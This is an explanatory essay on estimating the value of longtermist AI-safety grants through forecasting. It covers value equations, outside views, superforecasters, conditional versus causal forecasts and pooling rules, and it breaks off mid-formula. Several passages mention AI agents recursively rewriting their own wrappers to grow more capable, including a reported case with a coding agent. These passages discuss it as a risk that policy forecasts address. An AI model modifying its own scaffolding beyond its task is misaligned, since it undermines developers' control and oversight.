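# Estimating the value of longtermist interventions by combining expert and superforecaster forecasts

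## What is being estimated, and what is an outside view of it?

Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the far future. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney) describes the strong form roughly as the thesis that nothing about an action today matters more than its far-future impact. A longtermist intervention is an action or grant chosen mainly for its far-future effects, often because it might lower the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. To choose among these interventions, the foundations and private donors that fund them need some idea of how much each would achieve.

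Suppose a funder has $10 million and three applicants. One is an alignment research team trying to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, another is a campaign for a law requiring safety tests on the most capable systems, and the third is a fellowship that trains people to work on such problems. The applicants can report last year's papers, meetings with legislators or graduates, but not how much less likely their work has made a catastrophe. Even if no catastrophe happens, the funder won't know whether one would have happened without the money.

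In medicine, a randomised trial would settle such a question, but NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* that a trial here would need several copies of the world to run the intervention in. Intermediate results are easier to study. For example, one could compare applicants who barely got into the fellowship with those who barely missed it. But most interventions in this field come in very small numbers, and someone would still have to judge whether more graduates finding research jobs made extinction less likely. One response is to ask a group of people, called a panel, the same questions and pool their answers, which means combining them into one number by a stated rule.

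### The value equation

The panel first needs to know what it is estimating. *Existential Risk* follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as a threat of premature extinction for intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. If such a threat comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe. The word "premature" is needed because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does; Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, mentions the heat death of the universe. The clause about potential covers disasters that leave people alive but with no way back to a good future.

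A single grant can probably change this risk only slightly, so funders measure the change in basis points (0.01 percentage points each). *.01% Fund*, a proposal for a new funding agency, is named after this unit. The agency would look for projects that could remove more than one basis point of risk at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point, figures the proposal describes as off-the-cuff.

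The basic equation is then

value of the intervention = (change in the probability of catastrophe that it causes) × (value of avoiding the catastrophe).

"Causes" is meant strictly. The change is the difference the intervention makes with everything that does not depend on it held fixed. It helps to split it further:

change in probability = (baseline risk) × (share of that risk removed if the intervention succeeds) × (chance that the money brings success about).

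Suppose the funder puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 2%. The alignment team's method would remove 5% of that risk if it worked and developers adopted it, and there is a 10% chance that this happens only because of the grant. The expected reduction in risk is 2% × 5% × 10% = 0.01%, or one basis point. If the grant uses the whole $10 million, the price is $10 million per basis point.

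The middle factor is easy to misread. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk part 1* distinguishes relative from absolute reductions. A 10% relative cut lowers a risk of 80% to 72%, but a risk of 20% only to 18%. The 5% in the example is relative, so success would lower the risk from 2% to 1.9%. Someone who starts from a baseline of 10% and agrees with everything else will therefore value the same project five times as highly. Real disagreements about the baseline are at least that large. In one tournament, experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and generalists with strong forecasting records gave it 1%, the economist Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

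The last factor is a difference between two probabilities, which applicants have a strong incentive to overlook. If the testing law has a 40% chance of passing with the campaign and 30% without it, the campaign's funding gets credit for 10 percentage points, even if the law passes. If another donor would have paid for the same campaign anyway, the figure drops towards zero. It can also be negative. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, a research organisation's software for comparing charitable projects, lets an intervention fail or backfire at random in each simulated future, and its default settings for AI projects include a real chance that the work raises the risk. If the example included a 4% chance that the campaign backfires and does as much harm as the law would do good, the expected gain would fall from 1 basis point to 0.6.

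These factors are hard to guess for the fellowship because one graduate's effect on extinction is too small to picture. NunoSempere instead works from the top down, assuming that the whole AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it has 300 to 10,000 members, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that careers so far have lasted three to seven years. The resulting estimate is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction. This nearly 700-fold range can rule out a hopeless project but is too wide to rank two decent ones. SoGive, the organisation that commissioned the work, also doubted several of the inputs.

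The other factor, the value of avoiding catastrophe, depends on how many people would live afterwards, for how long, and what other dangers they would face. Rethink Priorities found that it depended mostly on how long humanity's successors last and how fast they spread through space, and nobody knows much about either. The funder in the example doesn't need to estimate this value if all three applicants aim to prevent the same catastrophe, because it multiplies each applicant's estimate equally and doesn't affect how they compare.

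It comes back when the alternative is something like antimalarial bednets, the benchmark for near-term benefits in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). NunoSempere cites a figure of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point, from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. The figure helps determine when reducing existential risk beats global development work. It is a poor guide to what a funder should pay, just as someone willing to pay $6,000 for good headphones should still buy the pair that costs $500. NunoSempere's own lower threshold, about $5.4 million per basis point, comes from imagining that funders concerned with existential risk spent all their money and brought the risk to zero.

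The equation greatly simplifies by assuming that an intervention has value only by changing the probability of catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' model makes the same assumption, so it leaves out projects to improve institutions' decisions or extend moral concern to more beings. Some critics reject the assumption altogether, but it is useful in practice because it gives every panel member the same quantity to estimate.

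### Inside and outside views

The funder has good reason to want estimates besides the applicants' own. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a school curriculum about judgement and decision making. After a year, Kahneman asked each member to write down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert also judged this team to be, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the work took another eight years.

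Kahneman and Dan Lovallo built on this episode in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). The team's first estimates came from an inside view, based on their own plan, their progress and the obstacles they could foresee. An outside view ignores those details and starts from how similar cases turned out. The expert knew how other teams had done, yet gave a first estimate as hopeful as everyone else's and did not consider those teams until Kahneman asked about them.

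Kahneman later cautioned in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the close match between the expert's figures and the outcome was "surely a fluke". His case for the outside view is more general. The forecaster takes a baseline from the record of similar cases, then adjusts it for what is known about the case at hand.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster

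1. picks a reference class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable;
2. works out how the outcomes in that class were distributed;
3. places the new project in that distribution.

Flyvbjerg studied transport, where rail projects had overrun their cost forecasts by 45% on average. The forecasts had not improved over decades, despite better data and models. Flyvbjerg blamed honest optimism and what the paper calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters skew the numbers to win approval. Grant applicants are susceptible to both. A reference class avoids these problems because the calculation doesn't use the applicant's opinion of the project.

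Flyvbjerg concedes that outside views can miss outcomes with no precedent and that reference classes are harder to choose for unfamiliar technologies. Existential catastrophe from AI is close to the worst case, since there is no record of other civilisations, with or without alignment research, to compare with ours. Reference classes are easier to find for other parts of the value equation, because past campaigns for safety laws and past training programmes have records of success and failure. A strict outside view can therefore help estimate the chance that the money brings success, but it is less useful for estimating the share of risk that success would remove, and of very little use for estimating the baseline risk.

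Perhaps because the strict version soon runs out of past cases to draw on, people began to use the term for other things. Daniel Kokotajlo complained about this in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*. Somebody had argued that one must rely on the outside view because no one has seen an AI system take off to general intelligence. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because the outside view works best with many past cases. Kokotajlo listed what people had meant by the phrase in hundreds of remembered conversations. The list included using reference classes, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on the matching list for "inside view". Deference was also on both lists in a way,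 since deferring to many people counted as outside and deferring to a trusted few counted as inside.

Kokotajlo accepts that each of these methods has its uses, but objects to calling them all "outside views" because the name gives them the good reputation that reference class forecasting gained through research. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the phrase involved a reference class, and proposed that people drop the phrase and name the method they are using.

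The wider usage has some justification. A person who defers to a panel does not model the case either, and can defend the choice statistically, on the grounds that the panel's forecasts have been accurate before, so this one probably is too. That is a reference class argument, but the reference class is now the panel's past forecasts, and the argument is only as strong as the resemblance between those forecasts and the new question.

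"Outside view" is used here in two of Kokotajlo's senses of the term, the record of similar cases and the pooled opinion of many informed people. Most of the evidence concerns pooled opinion. Even if panel members reason in detail about causes, their pooled forecast is an outside view for the funder, who uses the number without reconstructing their reasoning.

### Whose judgement

If deferring to forecasters requires a track record, the Good Judgment Project has the best-documented one. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid five university teams to compete at predicting world events. The project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than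 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that occurs scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, and one who always gives 50% scores 0.5.

The project also ran experiments on its volunteers. It found that people in teams forecast better than people working alone. It also ran a randomised trial of an hour of training in probability, biases and the outside view, which AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes. Each year it took the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in teams together. They did not slip back towards the average, as they should have if their success had been luck. *Identifying and Cultivating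 Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* credits talent, practice, motivation and the elite teams themselves, so a superforecaster who fills in a survey alone lacks part of what produced the record.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusual accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) puts them at about 1.5% of 14,300 tournament participants, who had volunteered because they were interested in forecasting. Their record is good evidence of how accurate they are on questions like those in the tournaments. But most of those questions ran for one to six months, and Muehlhauser (2019) concludes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that they provide little evidence about forecasts of ten years or more.

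Very small probabilities are a separate weakness. When an event fails to happen, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.01% have Brier scores only about 0.0002 apart, on a scale from 0 to 2, so the tournaments could hardly reward skill in that range. Mellers and colleagues found that rounding superforecasters' numbers to the nearest tenth made them less accurate, which suggests that they can reliably tell apart a dozen or so levels of probability, whereas a scale in steps of 0.01% has ten thousand. This is a strong practical argument for splitting the value equation, because a practised forecaster has some feel for probabilities such as 2%, 5% and 10% but not for 0.01%.

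Domain experts know the subject professionally but may have no forecasting record. Who counts as an expert is a matter of convention. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) counted people as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. They called this a crude stand-in for a test of competence. The choice of definition matters for AI risk, since people who work on it professionally often chose to do so because they think the risk is high.

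Prediction markets collect opinions through trading. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders collectively put the chance near 30%. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, if the contract pays out soon enough to be worth holding.

A deep dive deliberately takes the inside view. One or a few experts study a single intervention for days or months, and often write down a pathway model, which is a chain of steps from the grant to its final effect with a number for each. For the testing law, the steps might be passage, enforcement, detection of a dangerous system and a decision not to release it. The expert can make the same mistake as Kahneman's curriculum team. But unlike a panel member with ten minutes per question, the expert will have read the draft bill and found out whether the regulator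 has anyone who can run the tests.

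## What must forecasters be asked so that their answers show an intervention's effect?

Suppose every member of the funder's panel puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 2%. This supplies only the baseline risk in the value equation, because a member who believes the testing law would halve the risk and one who believes it would do nothing can both answer 2%. Each answer also depends on the member's guess about which laws will pass. Publishing a forecast can even make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to order distancing or vaccination, which then keeps cases down.

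Forecasting platforms deal with this by asking for a pair of conditional forecasts, one giving the probability of an outcome if some event happens and the other giving its probability if the event doesn't happen. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), users of the forecasting site gave Google's parent company a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in market value if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. For the testing law, the pair would be P(catastrophe if the law passes) and P(catastrophe if it does not). Someone who thinks the law is useless should normally give the same number for both.

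The funder also needs the grant's effect on the chance of adoption, which for the campaign in the earlier example was a rise from 30% to 40%. Then

change in P(catastrophe) = (rise in the chance of adoption) × [P(catastrophe if adopted) − P(catastrophe if not adopted)].

The formula assumes that the grant matters only through adoption and that the policy causes the whole difference in the brackets. The second assumption is often false.

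### The AI Pathways workshop

At a two-day workshop in 2023 called AI Pathways, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used conditional forecasts to compare AI policies. About 20 people took part, including technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters.

The organisers first wrote four stories about the year 2030. In one, society had chosen to stop AI development at about the level of a GPT-5, and in another an international body controlled the only superintelligent system. In one of the two bad stories, the human population was falling without most people noticing, and in the other humanity was already extinct. Experts then named developments that would push the world towards one story or another, and the organisers wrote questions about policies relevant to the twenty or so most important developments. On average, only 5 or 6 people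 answered each question. In the report Metaculus published that May, Will Aldred gave the medians and cautioned that they had "low to moderate resilience".

Several questions concerned agents such as Auto-GPT, which were new that spring. Each is a language model inside a "wrapper", a program that lets the model plan, use tools and send itself further requests through the developer's interface (API). The worry was recursive self-improvement, in which an agent rewrites its own wrapper and becomes more capable, including at the next rewrite. API restrictions would stop models from calling their own APIs. Export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language model above a set level of power.

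| Outcome | Condition | If it holds | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recursively improve their own wrappers | API restrictions | 67% | 90% |
| Agents recursively improve their own wrappers | API restrictions and export controls together | 60% | 90% |
| More than ten developers at the frontier in 2030 | US limits on the compute used in training | 68% | 51% |
| US limits on the compute used in training, by 2025 | A moderate AI disaster happens first | 30% | 10% |

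Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. Suppose a campaign raised this by 10 points, to 17%. The probability of recursive self-improvement would go from

0.07 × 67% + 0.93 × 90% = 88.4%

to

0.17 × 67% + 0.83 × 90% = 86.1%.

That is a fall of 2.3 points, or 10% of the 23-point gap between the two conditional forecasts. To turn this into a reduction in existential risk, the funder also needs a forecast of how much recursive self-improvement of this sort raises the chance of a catastrophe, which Metaculus did not publish. If it made a catastrophe one percentage point more likely, the campaign would remove 2.3 basis points of risk. A 10-point increase is also a lot to expect from a campaign when the starting probability is 7%.

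Participants gave mandatory reporting of large training runs by 2026 a 15% chance. In October 2023, about five months after the report came out, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reporting for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The forecast event therefore happened if "by 2026" meant at any time before 2026, but not if it meant that a federal rule was still in force when 2026 began. A question writer has to specify which is meant in advance. The difference would also matter to a funder, since a rule that lasts less than fifteen months is worth less than a permanent one.

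The 45% forecast that an open-source model would match GPT-4 by 2027 is easier to grade. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download, roughly matched the original GPT-4 on standard tests in July 2024. Some may object that Meta's licence was not truly open source, but DeepSeek's R1, released under a permissive licence in January 2025, also qualifies. The event therefore happened about two years before the deadline. Participants also gave a 50% chance that three of the largest AI companies would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain development or deployment. The commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 arguably count, because the signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set threshold. Participants gave a 40% chance that both main candidates would discuss AI meaningfully in the 2024 presidential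 debate. This did not happen, because Kamala Harris mentioned AI only in passing and Donald Trump did not take it up.

Participants were too slow about open models and, on the looser reading, about reporting rules. Their general view that meaningful US policy before 2027 was unlikely has held up better. These outcomes are too few to judge a panel's skill, and hardly any of them bear on the conditional pairs that a funder would want to use. In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrote its own wrapper and raised its score on a software benchmark from 20% to 50%. Recursive self-improvement in the workshop's sense has therefore arguably happened in a world without the API restrictions, which supports the 90% forecast. The 67% forecast was for a world with those restrictions, which never came about, so nobody can check it. Metaculus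 likewise scores only the forecast for the branch that came true when a condition resolves.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

A bigger difficulty would remain even if every forecast were perfect. It shows up in the last row of the table, where participants thought a disaster would make compute restrictions more likely. Assume a 20% chance of a disaster and imagine 1,000 possible worlds. A disaster happens in 200 of them, and 60 of those (30%) then adopt restrictions. Of the 800 worlds without a disaster, 80 (10%) adopt restrictions.

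Of the 1,000 worlds, 140 have restrictions, and 60 of those (about 43%) had a disaster. Of the 860 worlds without restrictions, 140 (about 16%) had a disaster. A panel that reasoned perfectly would report 43% and 16% as its conditional forecasts. A funder who subtracted one from the other would conclude that restrictions raise the risk of disaster by 27 percentage points, even though every disaster came before the restrictions and so could not have been caused by them.

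This happens in practice. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, reports asking the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion in damages, with and without a legislated pause in the training of frontier models before the end of 2026. The forecasts were about 62% with a pause and 8% without. The model gave the pause only a 1.5% chance, reasoning that Congress would act so fast only after some great shock, and that the shock would probably cause the damage. The answer is sensible for the question as worded, as FutureSearch points out, but it is useless to a legislator deciding how to vote.

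*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay by the blogger Dynomight, expresses the distinction in statistical notation. P(outcome | policy) is the probability of the outcome given that one *observes* the policy in place. P(outcome | do(policy)) is its probability if someone *puts* the policy in place. The two differ when the outcome helps bring about the policy, as in the disaster example, and also when something else drives both. A decision can also reveal what the decider knows or wants. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) discusses a market that implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Traders may have expected a no-fly zone to lead to clashes between NATO and Russian planes. But they may also have thought that leaders willing to declare one would be willing to send tanks.

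The workshop's most useful number has a version of this problem. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance and the combination of API restrictions and export controls a 5% chance. Taken together, these figures imply that five in seven of the worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. Self-improvement has a probability of 60% in worlds with both policies. For the average over all worlds with API restrictions to be 67%, it must then be about 85% in the remaining two sevenths, where the API restrictions stand alone:

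(5/7 × 60%) + (2/7 × 84.5%) ≈ 67%.

On these figures, API restrictions alone lower the probability of self-improvement from 90% to about 85%, and most of the 23-point gap comes from worlds that also have export controls. A campaign that raised the chance of API restrictions by 10 points, and did nothing for export controls, would lower the probability of self-improvement by about half a point instead of 2.3. The 85% is only rough, because medians from groups of five or six people may not be consistent with one another. But an advocate who quoted the 23 points as the effect of API restrictions would probably be including the effect of export controls.

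### Questions that come closer to the effect

Counting only disasters that happen after the policy is adopted excludes those that prompted the restrictions, but it can still leave a bias, because an early disaster may be a sign of more to come. Suppose a later disaster happens in 30% of the worlds that had an early one and in 5% of the rest, with or without restrictions. The correct conditional forecasts are then 15.7% with restrictions and 9.1% without, so a policy with no effect still looks harmful.

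The question can instead specify how the policy comes about. If the testing law passes next month only because two opponents get stuck in a snowstorm and miss the vote, forecasters can infer almost nothing else about the world from its passage. Dynomight discusses a similar idea from the economist Robin Hanson, a market in which bets count only if an election is nearly tied, so that chance more or less decides the winner. A real lottery is the surest method. A legislature won't hold one, but a funder could draw lots among applicants it rates about equally, and forecasters would then know that a grant was no sign of a better project. The weakness of all these methods is that they change what the panel is forecasting. A law that passes by a fluke may face repeal within a year because it lacks the supporters who would defend a law passed after a long campaign.

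Grants suit this approach better than laws. FutureSearch expects a conditional forecast to come close to a causal one under four conditions: a specific person makes the decision, that person supplies the context, the decision comes soon, and it is hard to reverse. A grant meets all four almost by definition, while a vote in Congress fails at least the first. FutureSearch admits that it did not fix its own example about the pause. A panel can therefore probably estimate P(adoption with the grant) with less confounding than P(catastrophe if adopted), though the funder needs both.

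Another remedy is to hold background facts fixed in the question. In the example above, the panel would forecast the outcome with and without the policy, first assuming an early disaster and then assuming none. Both forecasts would be 30% in the first case and 5% in the second, so the policy would no longer appear harmful. Choosing which facts to fix is hard. They must include whatever affects both the policy and the outcome, but nothing that the policy itself changes. For instance, if the question fixes the number of dangerous systems that companies release, a law that works by blocking releases will seem to do nothing. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI forecasters could work through that many, though how well they handle conditional questions is still uncertain.

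Forecasters need a short list of background assumptions. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) gave experts and forecasters one-page crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, along with assumptions about the countries' forces and military policies. It left open which party held power in the United States and told participants to allow for that in their probabilities. The estimates still varied enormously, because participants disagreed about how escalation works. Fixing the background ensures that participants judge the same situation, but they may still disagree about what would happen next. Someone must also decide how likely each background is before the funder can use the results.

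The simplest remedy is to ask for the causal effect directly. In a nuclear risk survey reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) told participants to count only what a policy would cause. For example, if the United States and Russia signed an arms control treaty, participants were to count the effect of limiting weapons, but not the improvement in relations that the treaty would signal. For the grant's part of the formula, they forecast each policy's chance of adoption, both as things stood and if a nonprofit received $500 million to pursue it. Together, these questions are close to the full set that a funder needs.

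"The causal effect" can mean several things. A grant may attract other donors if it is public but not if it is anonymous. FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to include all such reactions and to imagine advising the decision maker in person, but a funder could just as reasonably want the effect of the money alone. Panel members will interpret the term differently unless the question defines it.

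Forecasts of an intervention's effect also can't be scored against events, because the world will unfold either with the intervention or without it, not both. The closest test is to have people forecast the results of randomised trials on smaller questions. A funding proposal titled *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* distinguishes "state" forecasts, about what the world will look like, from "impact" forecasts, about what an action changes, and notes that most forecasting research concerns state forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's record, for example, consists largely of state forecasts.

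The evidence on impact forecasts is moderately encouraging. DellaVigna and Vivalt's *Forecasting Social Science* (2025) collected forecasts for 100 research projects and found that people overestimated treatment effects on average, but their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* examined seven large experiments and found that 65% of individual academic experts correctly picked the more effective of two policies, compared with 50% expected by chance. If forecasters also overestimate effects in AI policy, a funder should lower a panel's estimates and put more trust in its rankings. But those trials measured outcomes like consumption and vaccination, not the chance of a catastrophe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many expert panels, is experimenting with AI forecasters in Freeciv,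 a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

The last remedy is to ask about an outcome nearer than catastrophe, where probabilities are larger and answers arrive sooner. For *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee ran the company's AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals open for funding in July 2026. For each, the forecaster estimated the chance that a named outsider would take some costly, publicly documented action based on the project's work by the end of 2028. For a group developing tests for AI systems, that might mean a leading AI company using its tools in an official evaluation. The forecaster made separate estimates for no grant, a partial grant and the full request. It gave one journalism project a 78% chance of having its work cited in two official government proceedings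 with no grant, 79% with $50,000 and 81% with $171,000. The 78% allows for the possibility that other donors fund the project, so if the forecasts are right, the full grant itself adds three percentage points.

When forecasters are asked about a nearer outcome, the funder still has to work out how it affects the one that matters. The exercise left out projects that didn't suit the measure, such as shared workspaces and efforts to raise public awareness, and its author did not assume that a given gain was worth the same for every project. Even a question about mass death can leave out much of what matters to a longtermist. Williams and colleagues defined a nuclear catastrophe as one that kills more than 10 million people, and they caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness because much of a policy's value probably lies in preventing rarer and far larger wars. Linking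 the nearer outcome to the final one also takes another conditional forecast, in which forecasters can again mistake a sign for a cause. For example, companies that adopt a safety tool may have fewer accidents because they were already more careful.

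## How are many judgements combined into one number?

Suppose the funder asks five people for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, and they answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The value equation needs a single baseline risk. The obvious way to get one is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people:

(0.1% + 0.5% + 1% + 5% + 20%) / 5 = 5.3%.

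The median, which is the middle answer when they are put in order, is only 1%. Another common choice is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds together and takes the nth root, where n is the number of people:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n).

The five forecasts are odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 199, 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4. Their geometric mean is about 1 to 68, or a probability of 1.4%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

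Some forecasting teams then extremise the result, which means pushing it further from 50%. They raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^a.

With a = 1.5, the 1.4% becomes 0.18%.

These differences directly affect the estimated value of a grant. In the earlier example, the alignment team's $10 million grant had a 10% chance of removing 5% of the baseline risk.

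| Pooling rule | Baseline risk | Risk removed by the grant | Price per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.3% | 2.7 basis points | $3.8 million |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.7 basis points | $14 million |
| Median | 1% | 0.5 basis points | $20 million |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised (a = 1.5) | 0.18% | 0.09 basis points | $113 million |

With the same five answers, the grant is more than five times as valuable under the arithmetic mean as under the median. A funder using NunoSempere's lower threshold of about $5.4 million per basis point would approve it under the arithmetic mean and reject it under every other rule. The choice of rule matters less for ranking the three applicants, because they share the same baseline.

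The gap is so wide because one forecast, 20%, is far higher than the rest and accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic mean. If that person had said 40%, the arithmetic mean would be 9.3% and the geometric mean 1.7%, while the median would still be 1%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low forecasts. If the most optimistic forecaster had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, it would fall to 0.37%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four people said.

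### Which average?

The geometric mean has the better record on resolved questions. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule that averages log odds and then extremises. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the rule beat several widely used alternatives. On about 900 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean (on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better). All three averages were weighted towards recent forecasts. Without that weighting, the geometric mean scored 0.130, so the weighting improved accuracy more than the choice of average did.

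In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (2021), Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues compared 21 rules, though they could apply only some of them to all three datasets. One dataset contained predictions of whether published social science findings would replicate, and the other two came from the IARPA tournament. The arithmetic mean and the median were often among the worst rules, and an extremised arithmetic mean was generally the best. But the differences were small, with Brier scores from 0.09 to 0.10 in one dataset, and the researchers had tuned the extremising to outcomes they already knew. The unextremised average of log odds was mediocre on most measures in the replication data.

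*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why pushing an average forecast towards 0 or 1 can improve it. The first reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the best possible forecast is 99%, a person can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, so errors drag the arithmetic mean towards 50%. Using the median or the average of log odds largely avoids this problem, but not the second one, which is that sensible forecasters hedge because they know they are missing information. If five people say 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all five reasons could be more confident than any of them.

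The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean by imagining that one of five experts has the right model and the others add nothing, but nobody can tell which expert it is. The probability of catastrophe is then one fifth of the sum of the forecasts, which is their arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean also suits the funder's purpose, because the expected benefit of a grant rises in direct proportion to the baseline risk. Whether the risk is 20% or 5% therefore matters much more to the funder than whether it is 0.5% or 0.1%, even though the ratios are similar.

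The essay also shows that geometric pooling can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of the first event depends on whether anyone asked about the other two.

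A commenter on the essay replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter gave a similar example in which the tenth person has good evidence. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and give tiny probabilities. The tenth looks it up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says 1 in 10. The two sets of estimates are practically identical, so no formula that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

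The best rule also depends on what people report. In Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Geometric Pooling*, two people each toss the same coin 100 times, and one gets 70 heads while the other gets 30. Together they have 100 heads in 200 tosses, so the coin is probably close to fair. If they report a probability for every possible bias of the coin, geometric pooling gives a single peak at "fair", though it is wider than 200 tosses would justify. Arithmetic pooling gives two peaks, one on each side of the right answer. But if they report only the chance that the next toss lands heads, the arithmetic mean of their answers is about right. The funder's question is more like the one about the next toss. If the five forecasters had each studied an equal number of separate cases, the frequency across all the cases would be the arithmetic mean of their five frequencies.

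For AI risk, the arithmetic mean is probably the better choice when the result goes into a cost-effectiveness calculation. Forecasters have much the same public facts and seem to disagree mainly about which account of AI development to believe, so their forecasts resemble the outputs of several models, one of which is roughly right. The mean is the better choice only if the funder takes the 20% forecaster seriously. In a large online survey, a careless answer can badly distort the mean, so the median is safer. With five named people, the funder can ask the highest forecaster for reasons before deciding how much of the grant's value should rest on that forecast.

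### Very small probabilities

Results on ordinary questions can't show which mean works better for rare events, because the events in those questions were not rare. In the datasets Hanea and colleagues used, between 19% and 52% of the events happened or the claims proved true. When individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic and geometric means usually differ by no more than three percentage points, whereas for the five forecasts of catastrophe they differ almost fourfold. Much of the geometric mean's advantage may also come from being more extreme. On the Metaculus questions, when both means were extremised, the arithmetic mean scored 0.112 and the geometric mean 0.111.

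A direct test would need many resolved questions like the funder's. Of 100 such questions, about five would end in catastrophe if the right probability were 5.3%, and one or two if it were 1.4%. Nobody has such a set for existential catastrophe, and even 100 questions would leave some doubt.

Extremising is especially risky here. The correction that Baron and colleagues propose assumes that forecasters hedge towards 50%, but people who know nothing about a subject don't always start there, and a different starting point can reverse the direction of the correction. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. Their combined evidence justifies a forecast of 10% if both started at 50%, but 50% if both started at 10%.

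An extremising formula that allows for this is

new log odds = s + a × (m − s),

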